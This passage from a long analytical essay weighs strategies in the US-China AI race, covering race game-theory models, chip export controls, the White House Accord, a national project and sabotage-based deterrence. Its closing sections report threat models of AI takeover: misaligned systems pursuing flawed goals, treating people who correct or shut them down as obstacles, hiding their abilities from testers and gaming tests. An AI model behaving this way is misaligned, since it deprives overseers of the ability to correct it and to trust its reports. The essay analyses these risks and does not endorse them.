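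Officials have given little sign of thinking this way. If every month counts, as Sacks said, then every month spent on safety is a loss. Trump has said that winning would itself help with the risks. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead how big it had to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulation, because people keep finding new Chinese strengths to fear, such as electricity or talent, even while Chinese models trail on tests. This is a serious problem for the strategy, because without a number agreed in advance, the leader can always say that the lead is still too small to spend on safety.

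A larger lead may also make the rival more dangerous. Aschenbrenner expects that once the United States is clearly winning, it will offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs if China accepts limits on dangerous technology. He cites nuclear nonproliferation as the precedent. But no single winner imposed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five countries already had the bomb when it opened for signature in 1968, and the Soviet Union helped negotiate it.

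China could also act before the deal is offered. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American companies' work if it thought they were close to AGI, before their advantage became permanent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also warns that a winner-takes-all view of AI makes war over Taiwan more likely. Aschenbrenner himself expects tremendous incentives to strike first. Chinese state media already treat American policy as hostile. The *Global Times* called Amodei's proposals a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

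### Power in the winner's own country

The argument about obedient machines applies to elected leaders too. Today, a president who wanted to ignore a court or cancel an election would need the cooperation of thousands of officials and soldiers, many of whom might refuse. An army of AI systems that followed one person's orders would remove that obstacle in the United States as well as in China. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone who holds superintelligence will find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition. He hopes the American constitutional tradition will be strong enough to prevent this, but doesn't propose a way to ensure that it is.

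Kumari reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named two main risks from advanced AI: that people lose control of it, and that one person or company has too much power.

Supporters of the race can answer that the United States starts with independent courts, competitive elections and several rival AI companies, whereas a Chinese victory would start with one-party rule. This difference makes an American victory the better bet for anyone who must choose between the two. But these advantages are not guaranteed to last once the government depends less on its citizens' labour and consent. Amodei's coalition might help if several democracies held systems of similar strength, but it would help much less if the others only had access to American ones.

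The race strategy makes this problem harder. Several competing companies can check one another and the government, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Defense Department, but competition gives each of them a reason to hurry. A national project could slow down without worrying about domestic rivals, but it would put the strongest AI under one chain of command, and no outside company would be in a position to refuse the government's demands.

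## How competition changes the risk each developer takes

A developer that fears losing a race may skip precautions even when it knows they matter. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this idea, and much of the later work on AI races builds on it or disagrees with it.

### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

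A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain equals the loss when

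*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

For two bitter enemies with µ = 1, the formula gives a safety level of one half and a 50% chance of disaster. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5. But either team could then gain by lowering its safety level slightly, so complete safety isn't stable.

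Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for better-informed teams. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

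Extra teams usually add danger, because each team is less likely to win and therefore less likely to suffer from its own recklessness. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and so does a higher µ, which means that capability counts for more relative to corner-cutting.

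Developers take more risk when they know where they stand in the race than when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety precautions to stay ahead. There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simplified race chose unsafe development more often, though a laboratory game is very different from a decision by a company or a government.

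### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* explains that the argument "if we don't build it, they will" has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other does too, and races only if it expects the other to race. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

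Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that one model can produce either game. Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A careful country facing an accelerating one comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss *c* from the added danger.

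Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the country choosing the row. With a shared cost of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other restrains | Other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Accelerate** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

With a shared cost of 3, it is a stag hunt:

| | Other restrains | Other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
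| **Restrain** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Accelerate** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

The game changes when *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), which is 2 in this example. Which game the countries are playing therefore depends on how much better it is to come first than second, how much cutting corners improves the odds of coming first, and how much acceleration harms everyone. Governments act on their beliefs about these things, so two countries could be in a stag hunt and still behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

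A stag hunt doesn't guarantee restraint either. With the payoffs in the second table, a country should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will too.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries earn money from ordinary AI while they wait. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint becomes stable even in the first table, provided careful development earns 0.11 more per round than breaking the agreement would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 1 more per round. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI seems far away.

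### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. They grant the race's supporters that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that three dangers follow from these premises.

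The first is war, because a rival that believes those premises will see the leader's project as a threat to its existence and may attack before the project is finished. Secrecy doesn't solve this, since the rival can keep up by stealing the research if its spies get in, and has more reason to attack if they don't. A rival might hold off if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

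The second danger is that the system's makers lose control of it, which they could not survive if it can defeat every army. The system would probably have to improve extremely fast to get so far ahead of its rivals, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Finally, even if the system obeys, whoever commands it could use it to overthrow their own government.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Their printed payoff table doesn't match this description. When its rival races, a state gets 2 for restraint and 1 for racing, so restraint would be best whatever the rival does. Swapping the 2s and 0s in the table gives the game they describe. A state then needs to be only 11% sure that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice, because mutual restraint is worth 10 and a mutual race only 1. This supports their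 claim that verification could be far from perfect, but the earlier example required two-thirds, so the confidence a state needs depends heavily on the payoffs.

In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is 90% confident that it can control a superintelligence. It sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% one. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse the decision, as would a more pessimistic view of alignment. A government that thought control was easy and did not expect to be attacked could race without contradicting itself.

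Supporters of the race can also drop the first premise and expect a large but not decisive advantage. A rival would then be less likely to attack, but the case for racing would be weaker.

The best reply comes from Tan (2025), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which considers a race that has already started. If both sides suffer the same catastrophe whoever causes it, the loss cancels out when each side compares its choices. In the right-hand columns of the two tables above, where the other country accelerates, accelerating beats restraint by 2 points whether the shared loss is 1 or 3, and it would do so even if the loss were 1,000. Tan concludes that even a threat to human survival would not slow such a race, and that smaller disasters would not work as warnings as long as the winner still took everything.

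Katzke and Futerman accept that a state should race if its rival will. Their argument is therefore a good reason to negotiate before a race begins, or to negotiate a way out of one, but not a reason for one country to stop alone. Tan would change the payoffs by making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, or by sharing the winner's prize.

### Can one side reduce the danger alone?

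Tan's conclusion holds only if one side's caution does not make a catastrophe less likely. In some later models it does, so the size of the catastrophe matters again.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose to race or pause, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing country wins. For evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest, under one set of the paper's values, both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

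That last result depends on an unusual meaning of "pause". In the model, a country that pauses still wins about 18% of the time against one that races, and its wins are always safe. This is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt, so the model is weaker evidence about a real moratorium than Roussel and colleagues suggest.

Their formulas also raise a problem for anyone who wants a bigger lead in order to slow down later. Suppose one country would win nine times out of ten if both made the same choice. That country pauses, even alone, once a catastrophe is about as bad as a safe victory is good. The country behind keeps racing until a catastrophe is 3.7 times as bad. Between those two thresholds, the leader pauses while the other country tries to overtake it.

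Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, so a leader can reduce the danger by slowing down. The outcome depends on λ, the rate at which disasters strike once AI has outrun safety:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing is stable.
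- Between that and (1 − *g*)α, either racing or restraint is stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, racing is no longer stable but restraint is.

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both lines, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

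Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. If firms can hide new models until release, a firm that breaks an agreement can build a lead before its rival responds, so secrecy makes restraint harder. Both results can be right, because teams in the 2013 model choose only once and can't use what they learn to hold a rival to a promise. Knowing that a competitor is close behind may tempt a company to cut corners, but being able to see that the competitor is keeping an agreement removes a reason to break it.

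Gan (2026) finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that a common rule among companies achieves much more than one firm's restraint. In Gan's main scenario, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The rule that would maximise their joint payoff extends this to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6%. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from another group's scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the percentages.

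Devoting more compute to safety also helps less than it appears to. When all three laboratories have to use 25% of their compute for safety instead of 5%, they respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan finds that the laboratories would slow down if each immediately published everything it learned about improving capabilities, because none could then get ahead. But foreign competitors, which the model leaves out, could read those publications too.

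More competitors generally means more risk, as in work from 2013. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. It also finds that once the market is big enough, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also make AI safer. If a company takes visible precautions and still succeeds, researchers will want to work there and customers will want its products. Its rivals then have to copy the precautions or lose researchers and customers, and regulators can require what one company has shown to be practical. The company needs to be near the frontier for this to work. According to *Two Anthropics*, Anthropic reasons that less careful laboratories would otherwise set the standard.

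Amodei's main evidence is that competitors have copied Anthropic. He points to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which helped Anthropic attract recruits before other companies built their own teams. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only cause. Customers may sometimes reward a principled stand too. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company stood up to the Pentagon.

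*Don't rely on a race to the top* says that competition makes companies fix faults that annoy their customers, but probably won't get every developer to adopt safe enough practices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, one developer that falls short could be fatal, because a team that skimps on precautions is more likely to win and only the winner's precautions count. Competition also affects the company setting the example. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the laboratories "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety.

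Anthropic also adds a strong competitor to the race it wants to make safer. In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories and 75% with three. To bring the risk back to about 53%, the newcomer would have to get all three to devote five times as much of their compute to safety. Publishing a good policy is unlikely to have that much influence. Anthropic's best defence is that some other company might have taken its place at the frontier and cared less about safety.

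## How a state would win and keep a lead

The United States has no national project to build superintelligence. It helps private companies build AI faster, restricts the chips that China can buy, and has persuaded six companies to promise to police themselves.

### The Action Plan

The administration released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan gives federal agencies more than 100 instructions, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan And Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), and groups them under three pillars. Under the innovation pillar, agencies are to remove rules that slow AI companies down, encourage open-weight models and use more AI themselves, including in the military. The infrastructure pillar covers faster permits for data centres and chip factories, a bigger electricity grid, and high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence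 agencies. The diplomacy and security pillar covers selling American AI to allies and enforcing chip export controls more strictly.

Safety is a smaller part of the plan. About five of the 30 action items that the White House lists concern it, including research on interpreting and controlling models, tests for national security risks, and biosecurity. Ford (2025) notes in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that one of the plan's guiding principles is to stop malign actors from stealing American technology. This principle fits poorly with encouraging open-weight models, which a Chinese developer can download.

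### Chip export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips. Its policy has changed direction several times, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts:

- October 2022: BIS restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It tightens the rules over the next two years.
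- January 2025: the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights. In May the Trump administration says it won't enforce the rule.
- January 2026: BIS starts to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse them.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that Chinese-owned companies need licences wherever they are based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that a gap in enforcement may have let some of them buy better chips without a licence for 18 months, though officials dispute that there was a gap.
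- 19 November 2026: a new rule restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres and formally cancels the Diffusion Rule.

The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for selling it to China. An American laboratory must test the chips, American orders come first, and shipments to China can't exceed half the number shipped to US customers. The buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

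These checks haven't always worked well. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* describes one approved buyer whose listed address was vacant when the *New York Times* visited. The buyer's owners had ties to an investment firm that the US government had restricted.

China then turned most of the chips away. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that very few had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. By November about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in one quarter, but it stopped shipping them in November without explaining why, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

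Chinese companies that can't buy American chips can rent them in data centres abroad, and the November rule restricts this. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The limit is far below what frontier training needs, but high enough to exempt smaller customers. The rule also covers chips that are already installed if the data centre later starts renting them to Chinese companies on that scale. Exports of most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because BIS thinks smugglers may use these countries as a route to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers.

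Enforcement remains the weak point of chip controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the controls rely on officials knowing who uses a chip after its sale and whether someone has diverted it through a third country, but provide no way to find out. The November rule requires exporters to ask data centres who owns their customers, so enforcement depends heavily on the data centres' honesty and record-keeping.

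The US government has also applied export law to models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a government letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. The November rule removed the Diffusion Rule's standing control on model weights, but the law that gives BIS its powers hasn't changed.

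### The White House Accord

In September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is the US government's name for all AI, although the commitments concern frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers:

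1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

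CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed to a timetable. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for the controls in place, and their board committees should have met to review compliance.

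The Accord is not law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. An auditor could therefore find a serious danger and have no power to stop the company from going ahead. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), under the text it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law. The law firm also warns that the companies' regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

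American policy therefore mixes several approaches:

| Measure | Approach | Can the government enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits, more electricity and chip factories | Racing | Not needed, because companies want these things |
| Limits on China's access to chips | Racing | Yes, through licences and penalties |
| H200 sales to China and AI exports to allies | Competing for markets | Partly, through conditions on the sales |
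| Government review of models before release | Voluntary oversight | No |
| White House Accord | Self-regulation | No |

The legally binding measures are aimed mainly at China. A US company that skipped a safety check to release a model sooner would be breaking a promise to the White House, but not a federal rule.

### Have the controls slowed China down?

Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months. In the Stanford University figures that Caixin Global (2026) reports, the best American model is only 2.7% ahead. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third on an independent index of model quality. Moonshot's own tests showed it beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks, according to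 scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Critics of the controls see these results as evidence of failure. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that a shortage of chips encouraged Chinese developers to build models that use less computing power and that customers can run themselves. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American rules. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run, and that Chinese companies are catching up in memory chips. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), Chinese-made chips already dominate their home market.

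Supporters of the export controls can point to the Institute for Progress's estimate that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. They can argue that the controls are working and that China has kept up by copying American models. DeepSeek's success doesn't refute this, because it may only show that the first rules were too loose. The H800 chip, which DeepSeek used, was almost as fast as the chip it replaced, and BIS banned it in October 2023.

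The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without them. It has been even harder since January 2026, because Beijing has been refusing chips that Washington was willing to sell. The controls have probably made Chinese AI more expensive to train and limited how many copies China can run, but they haven't kept its best models more than about a year behind. The number of copies could matter more if AI systems take over AI research, because a country with 16 times the computing power could run many more of them.

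### How a national project would work

Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, set out in detail what one would have to do.

The government would first have to bring the laboratories together. It could nationalise them, form a partnership with them or back one company and absorb the others. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, might provide the legal power. Money, chips and help with security might persuade companies to join voluntarily. Allied countries could join too. A merger would end the race between American companies and pool the country's researchers and computing power, which should extend its lead.

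The project would then have to protect its work. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without paying to train it, and one who learns the training methods can build a similar model. Barnett and Scher say that companies guard their methods poorly and perhaps their weights too. The project would also need protection from its own AI systems, because a misaligned one could act like a disloyal employee with access to everything.

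The state's leaders would need to know how far ahead they were, which is difficult when a rival keeps its best models secret. Even a model they could test might have been trained to hide its abilities. They might pause for safety longer than their lead allowed if they overestimated it, or rush unnecessarily if they underestimated it.

The dangerous part begins when AI systems take over the research. Barnett and Scher want the project to prepare a list of safety problems for those systems to work on in advance, since human experts will be too busy to write one later. They also want a plan that ends with either a demonstrably safe system or a clear warning that the project should stop.

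To gain a strategic advantage from a very capable AI, the project would still have to turn it into weapons, defences or economic power that other countries couldn't match. Barnett and Scher suggest choosing a particular capability beforehand and building AI just good enough to produce it, which might be much safer than building superintelligence and then deciding what to do with it. Replacing human staff with AI workers could make a country far richer even if the AI didn't improve any further. The leader might also win without fighting, by demonstrating its strength and offering to share the benefits, as Aschenbrenner expects. But other countries couldn't enforce that offer against a state that could defeat them all.

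Finally, to bring the project to an end, its leaders would have to prevent anyone else from building dangerous AI, perhaps through surveillance abroad, without creating a permanent dictatorship at home or overseas. Barnett and Scher would prefer them to switch to a halt before then. A merger would make a halt easier because there would be fewer developers to stop. But the people running the project would have to give up their power, and rivals would have to stop as well, so Barnett and Scher want the warning signs, and the person who must act on them, settled in advance.

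They list seven ways the whole effort could fail:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or hostile states obtain dangerous AI.
3. A rival attacks or sabotages the project, or the countries go to war.
4. Progress stalls because the project lacks computing power or current methods reach their limits.
5. The developers lose control of a misaligned system.
6. The AI works, but it doesn't produce a decisive advantage, for example because rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
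7. Someone uses the AI to seize power, or the government can't agree to use it at all.

Any one of these would defeat the project's aims. If the project had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each, it would succeed only 21% of the time. The real risks are connected, and nobody knows the percentages, but the calculation shows how demanding the strategy is even when each step looks manageable.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

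A national AI project would most resemble the Manhattan Project in motive and scale. American leaders started the atomic bomb programme partly because they feared that Nazi Germany would get there first, much as supporters of a national AI project fear China. Barnett and Scher note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost about half a percent of US economic output in their peak years, which would be roughly $150 billion today. Private American investment in AI is already higher, at $285.9 billion according to Caixin Global, though part of that goes to ordinary products. A national project would need the government's legal powers and security services more than its money.

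Other parts of the comparison with the Manhattan Project fail. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that rivals could see an enormous AI data centre from space and attack it, whereas Germany and Japan could not bomb Los Alamos. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States are Chinese nationals, so a project that admitted only Americans would lose much of its talent. Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence could have goals of its own. The physicists also knew what they were trying to build, whereas nobody could specify a superintelligence's abilities beforehand.

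The two efforts may also differ in how much risk they accept. Before the first nuclear test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the highest acceptable probability at three in a million, and calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race could accept a more than 10% chance of losing control.

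### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

China might sabotage an American project before knowing whether it would succeed. In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using the threat of such sabotage to prevent a race, in a scheme they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that comes close to dominating the others through AI should expect them to disable its project. If every state expects this, none has much reason to seek dominance through AI.

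A superintelligence would threaten rivals whether its developers kept control of it or lost it, so rivals would have a reason to act against the project. They could respond with spying, covert interference, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues think this kind of deterrence already exists and that governments should make it more stable.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers don't attack because the victim would still be able to retaliate. But MAIM relies on stopping a project before it finishes, and several conditions have to hold:

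- *Visible projects.* States must be able to tell when a rival is getting close. They could rely on spies at first and add inspections later.
- *Vulnerable data centres.* Nobody can hide or protect a project completely. Building a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to try, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.
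- *Known red lines.* Each state must understand what would provoke an attack. The main candidate is full recursive self-improvement.
- *Controlled escalation.* Rivals should agree on an order of responses, so that nobody mistakes interference with a data centre for the start of a war. Countries should also build data centres far from cities and make it clear which ones only serve ordinary customers.

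States must also keep terrorists and reckless governments from obtaining large numbers of chips, since threats may not deter them. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the stalemate to last for decades, but they hope it will give states time to negotiate ways of checking on one another.

Barnett and Scher point out that a strategy based on the threat of sabotage needs security good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but poor enough for foreign governments to watch the project and disable it. A national project would try to keep out both terrorists and foreign governments. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under either strategy, but think the threat of sabotage carries less danger of losing control of AI because it slows development.

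### Criticisms and the reply

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The most serious objection came from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a think tank. They argued that a state threatened with attack loses its project whether it gives in or carries on and is attacked, so it may decide it has nothing to lose by carrying on.

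A simple calculation shows the force of this. Let *V* be the value of success, *p* the chance that rivals stop the project, and *C* any further cost of being stopped. Giving up is worth zero. The threat deters the project only if

*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *V*

If a state loses nothing when its attempt fails (*C* is zero), trying is worthwhile even if sabotage works 99% of the time. If sabotage works 90% of the time, *C* must be more than a ninth of *V*, the value of winning, to deter the attempt. If it works half the time, *C* must be greater than *V*, which would be hard to arrange when the prize is world domination.

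Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even if no attack follows, the threat forces the state to spend money on protecting its project that it could have spent on research. Rivals could also respond more harshly at each stage. They think the policy would be useful even if it only slowed the project or pushed it towards less dangerous methods. That is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than saying no state would make the attempt.

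Other objections concern what states can know. Rehman and colleagues worry that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack a project that wasn't close to success. Jason Ross Arnold argues that sudden advances could surprise governments. David Abecassis argues that full recursive self-improvement might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts expect the process to take months or years. They add that hidden progress would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help.

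The red line is harder to observe than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. They distinguish AI that assists human researchers from fully automated research, but companies are moving gradually from the first to the second. From outside, a data centre looks much the same whether or not people are directing the AIs doing the research. Hendrycks and Khoja say that red lines needn't be exact, since the United States has deterred cyberattacks on its power grid without defining precisely what would provoke a nuclear response. But an attack that blacks out a country is obvious to everyone, unlike a change in who is designing the next model.

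Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether a country only months ahead could gain a decisive advantage. They also argue that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because a victim of sabotage may not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that recursive self-improvement could turn a short lead into a long one. They say MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because the prospect of sabotage discourages a project no matter who the saboteur would be. This argument helps with deterrence but not with controlled escalation. A government that thinks the sabotage was an accident won't take it as a warning to stop, and one that blames the wrong country could start a war with that country.

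The RAND critics also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence, because they see the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike Iran, however, China and the United States have nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Either might see an attack on its largest data centres as an attack on its economy, especially when they also serve millions of ordinary customers.

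## The case for stopping development

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project could start a war, so supporters of a halt want governments to stop such projects by agreement. The fullest version of their argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Barnett and Scher work. In outline:

1. Developers may build superintelligence soon.
2. No known method would reliably control it.
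3. The first serious failure could be irreversible, so developers can't rely on trial and error.
4. No developer or country can remove the danger by stopping alone.
5. States should therefore stop development together.

MIRI's *The Problem* gives no firm date for superintelligence, but the institute's researchers would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still 20 years away. Supporters of a race expect it at least as soon, but disagree with MIRI about whether it can be controlled.

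### Why a superintelligence might be uncontrollable

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its behaviour scores well. Engineers don't write the model's goals directly, and nobody can yet read them from those numbers. MIRI compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which once led them to nutritious food and now leads them to junk food. A model that learns to please its evaluators could likewise end up pursuing something that only coincided with pleasing them during training.

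Researchers split the alignment problem in two. *Outer alignment* means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue. *Inner alignment* means getting the system to adopt that goal. MIRI considers both unsolved and thinks inner alignment is the more basic problem.

A wrong goal becomes more dangerous as systems get better at long tasks. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about its opponent, yet it works around every obstacle to winning. A system that carries out long projects in the real world needs similar persistence, and people who try to correct it or switch it off are also obstacles. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources, including those people need to live. MIRI describes a superintelligence as at least equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as humans. They would do about 200 years of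 thinking each week, although experiments would slow them down. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that an AI with a flawed goal will pursue it relentlessly. A model that games its tests or misunderstands its task is misaligned, but it needn't be trying to take power, and people could survive that kind of failure and fix it. The 90% figure depends on most failures involving power-seeking.

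### One chance to get it right

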